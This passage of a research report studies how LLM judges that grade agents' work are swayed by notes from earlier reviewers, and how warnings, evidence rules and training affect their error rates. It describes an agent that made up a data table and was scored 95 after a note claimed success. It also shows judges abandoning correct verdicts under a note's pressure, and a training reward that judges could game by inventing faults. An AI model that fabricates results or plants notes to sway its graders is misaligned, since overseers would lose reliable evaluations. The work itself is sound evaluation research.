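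Brown and colleagues suggest two reasons why software repairs reversed the pattern. The runs often contained passing tests that the agent had written or run, which makes a note claiming success easier to believe. The benchmark is also widely used, so the judges may have seen its problems in training.

A judge can therefore be too generous when left alone and still condemn good work when somebody else has criticised it.

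### Investigating and then deferring

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful reversals, in which a correct verdict became wrong, into three types.

In over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. One agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the rows, checked the required fields, compared individual records and found no problems. It had approved the run with a confidence of 0.99 when it judged without the note. Once the note was included, it wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success but that it would "defer to the expert's judgment", and it failed the run.

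A judge hallucinates when it invents a fact or a requirement. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, but then decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the evaluation would use a different one. The judge's own commands had shown that the backup folder was the one being evaluated.

Under-investigation occurs when the judge stops checking at the first sign that the note is right. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a company's employee data but made up a table of 12 people. The judge without the note queried the real tables, found about 300,000 employees and scored the run 25 out of 100 for completeness. The judge with a note saying the run had succeeded made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real tables, and scored the run 95.

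A panel of three models sorted the judges' harmful reversals into over-trust, under-investigation and hallucination (invented evidence). Over-trust made up 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, while the open models' errors were spread more evenly over the three types. Three people then labelled 97 of the reversals and found 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The panel had labelled 26 of those 97 as hallucination and the people labelled only nine, so the panel probably overcounted hallucinations.

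Having the judge take more steps is unlikely to fix over-trust. The Claude judges accepted wrong answers slightly more often when they had taken more steps, and the open models did so slightly less often. Nobody controlled the number of steps, so the difficult runs may have required more steps and also made the correct verdict less clear.

### Warnings and evidence rules

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The one-line warning instructed the judge to treat any earlier review as possibly unreliable and reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The evidence rule required it to list the task's requirements, cite something it had observed for each, and pass the run only if it could do this for every requirement. A longer set of guidelines, based on the judge's past mistakes, instructed it to verify claims and not to invent requirements. The fourth remedy was a second pass,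 without tools, that reviewed each rejection and reversed any that cited no specific failure.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence rule | 16% | 19% |
| Guidelines from past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| Review of rejections | 16% | 29% |

The evidence rule did little because a judge can have the right evidence and still trust the expert over it. In the database case, the judge had already cited the 200 correct rows when it marked the run as a failure.

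The warning was the most effective remedy, but it also removed most of the corrections, including some worth keeping. About a third of the helpful reversals, across all four judges, came from a new and decisive check. In one case, the judge could not open a page listing a director's favourite films. Without the note it assumed the agent's claim was plausible, but with the note it found an archived copy that disproved it.

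Whether the warning helps depends on how often the outside opinion is right. Suppose a judge gets 75 of 100 verdicts right and a note contradicts every verdict. At the rates in the table, the judge ends with about 69 correct verdicts without the warning and 74 with it. The warning stops helping if the note is right in more than about 42% of the disagreements, as a competent reviewer's note might be. Brown and colleagues also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against unanticipated influences.

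Shah and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their test of outdated citations, where a faulty record had led judges to miss errors they otherwise caught. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or presenting it as an unverified note, led Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to catch most of these errors again. Gemma 4 26B caught at most 5 of the 13 it had missed because of the record. But false alarms also returned, as judges again treated some standards as replaced when a newer document had only amended them.

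The wording and attributed source of an earlier finding also affect how readily a judge accepts it. In a separate experiment, Sonnet 4.6 marked which of seven or nine kinds of error a failed run contained. It added 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked when a note asserted that the run contained all of them, but only 22% when the note said that an expert had flagged them and that they should be verified. Claims attributed to an earlier language-model judge had about half the effect of those attributed to a domain expert (38% against 80%). A pipeline that passes suspected errors from one judge to another should therefore present them as claims to check.

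### Prompts that ask for faults

The opposite approach is to tell the judge to be sceptical from the start. Anthropic described an example in March 2026, in which one Claude agent built web applications and another tested them in a browser and graded them. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but rated them as minor and approved the work anyway. An engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for verdicts that differed from their own, and rewrote the prompt. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

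The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. The account includes no error rates, so it's unclear whether the stricter evaluator also rejected more good work.

In controlled tests, more demanding prompts often make judges reject more correct answers. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict raised its false rejection rate from 26% to 59% on HumanEval and from 36% to 74% on MBPP. Asking for a corrected program as well raised it further. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MBPP, the longest prompt changed only the threshold for accepting a program, not the ability to tell correct programs from buggy ones. By the formulas used throughout this report, $d'$ was 1.29 with both the shortest and the longest prompt. Asking for reasons doesn't always make a judge stricter. When Mistral Small had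 to explain its verdicts on HumanEval, it accepted more buggy programs (15%, up from 7%) and rejected fewer correct ones.

The paper proposes testing the judge's objection by running both the original program and the judge's suggested repair. This can expose an invented fault, but it needs trustworthy tests, and people often use a judge because they don't have any.

Tests on legal citations gave much the same result. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) added instructions for checking a citation against the cited page. With these instructions, models flagged more of the bad citations but also more of the sound ones, raising their false alarm rates by 1 to 25 points. The increase was largest for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6.

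Describing the possible faults can work better than urging the judge to find one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested prompts for judges on chains of reasoning with known errors. Adding definitions of three kinds of error (omission, contradiction and hallucination) to a general prompt that asked whether the reasoning contained a mistake raised the detection of omissions by 48 points without increasing false alarms. A further instruction to check for a missing premise raised detection of omissions by another 11 points, but it also increased false alarms on sound reasoning from 20% to 50% and made the judge worse at finding the other two kinds of error.

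Some of the errors that judges appear to invent come from asking them the wrong question. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), judges asked whether answers were faithful often flagged ones that people had labelled factually correct. Asking about factual correctness instead reduced these false alarms for nearly all the judges. Putting the faithfulness question in the new prompt's format made no detectable difference.

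### Training judges to find real errors

Training can change how well a judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as well as its threshold for accepting an answer, but only if the training rewards the right thing. In an early example from OpenAI, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code, then rated whether models' critiques caught them and, separately, whether the critiques contained invented bugs or nitpicks. The separate rating matters because a model can catch more bugs by writing long critiques that object to many things.

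Recent general-purpose models still differ widely in how they judge faulty work. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them as judges on 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems, chosen partly because another model's verdicts on them were inconsistent. Experts labelled each proof and located any errors. The fourth column below counts a rejection only if the judge's reasons also matched the experts'. The last two columns are calculated from the TPR and TNR.

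| Judge | TPR | TNR | TNR with sound reasons | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 73% | 55% | 1.42 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% | 1.32 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% | 1.53 | −0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% | 1.49 | −1.05 |

Claude Opus 4.8 told valid proofs from invalid ones about as well as GPT-5.5 did, but it accepted 62% of the invalid ones because its threshold for acceptance was so low. GPT-5.5's higher true negative rate overstates how well it finds errors, because a strict judge gets credit for rejecting an invalid proof even if the fault it names isn't there. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons, compared with about 8% of Opus 4.8's.

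Kong and colleagues trained a specialised judge to avoid both problems. Most of their roughly 2,000 expert-labelled proofs were faulty, so training on these alone could have taught the judge to reject nearly everything. To prevent this, they had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models had approved. Some of these may still be wrong, since GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs in the table. They then rewarded the judge for matching the experts' analysis as well as their verdict. The finished system accepts a proof only if all eight separate passes approve it, a veto like those described earlier. It scored 82.1 out of 100 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5.

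Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, show how a reward can encourage invented faults. Their judge gave each proof a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 and earned

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|)$$

where $s$ is the experts' score and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form. If a proof deserves 0, a judge that gives it 0 earns the full reward, even if it has missed the real error and made up another one. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

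The change improved the judge's reasons but not its verdicts. The quality figures may overstate the improvement, because they come from the same model that the judge was trained to get high ratings from. Sound reasons are still valuable when a person or another model has to act on them.

The second model also helped label new proofs, because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. The system analysed each proof several times and had the second model check every reported fault. It labelled a proof faulty only if enough of the harshest analyses passed this check, and correct if the checks confirmed no faults. It discarded the remaining proofs or passed them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

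A trained judge can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so the judge might accept more of the mistakes that models make naturally.

### Choosing how strict to be

The right amount of strictness depends on what happens after a rejection. Trębacz and colleagues report a fault to a programmer only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking it and the harm from a false alarm:

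$$P(\text{correct}) \cdot C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \cdot C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

They deliberately let their reviewer miss some bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that interrupts them with false alarms. Programmers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments. They consider an over-sensitive judge acceptable for assigning rewards during training, which fits the earlier finding that false rejections mostly delay learning, while systematic false acceptances can derail it.

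False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, a judge that catches every fault but wrongly flags 1% of good outputs will raise about ten false alarms for each real fault. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, an education company that runs 21 model-based judges. The company softened the judges' prompts and kept a set of severe failures to check that the judges still caught them. For some judges, it also used a panel that passes an output if any member approves it.
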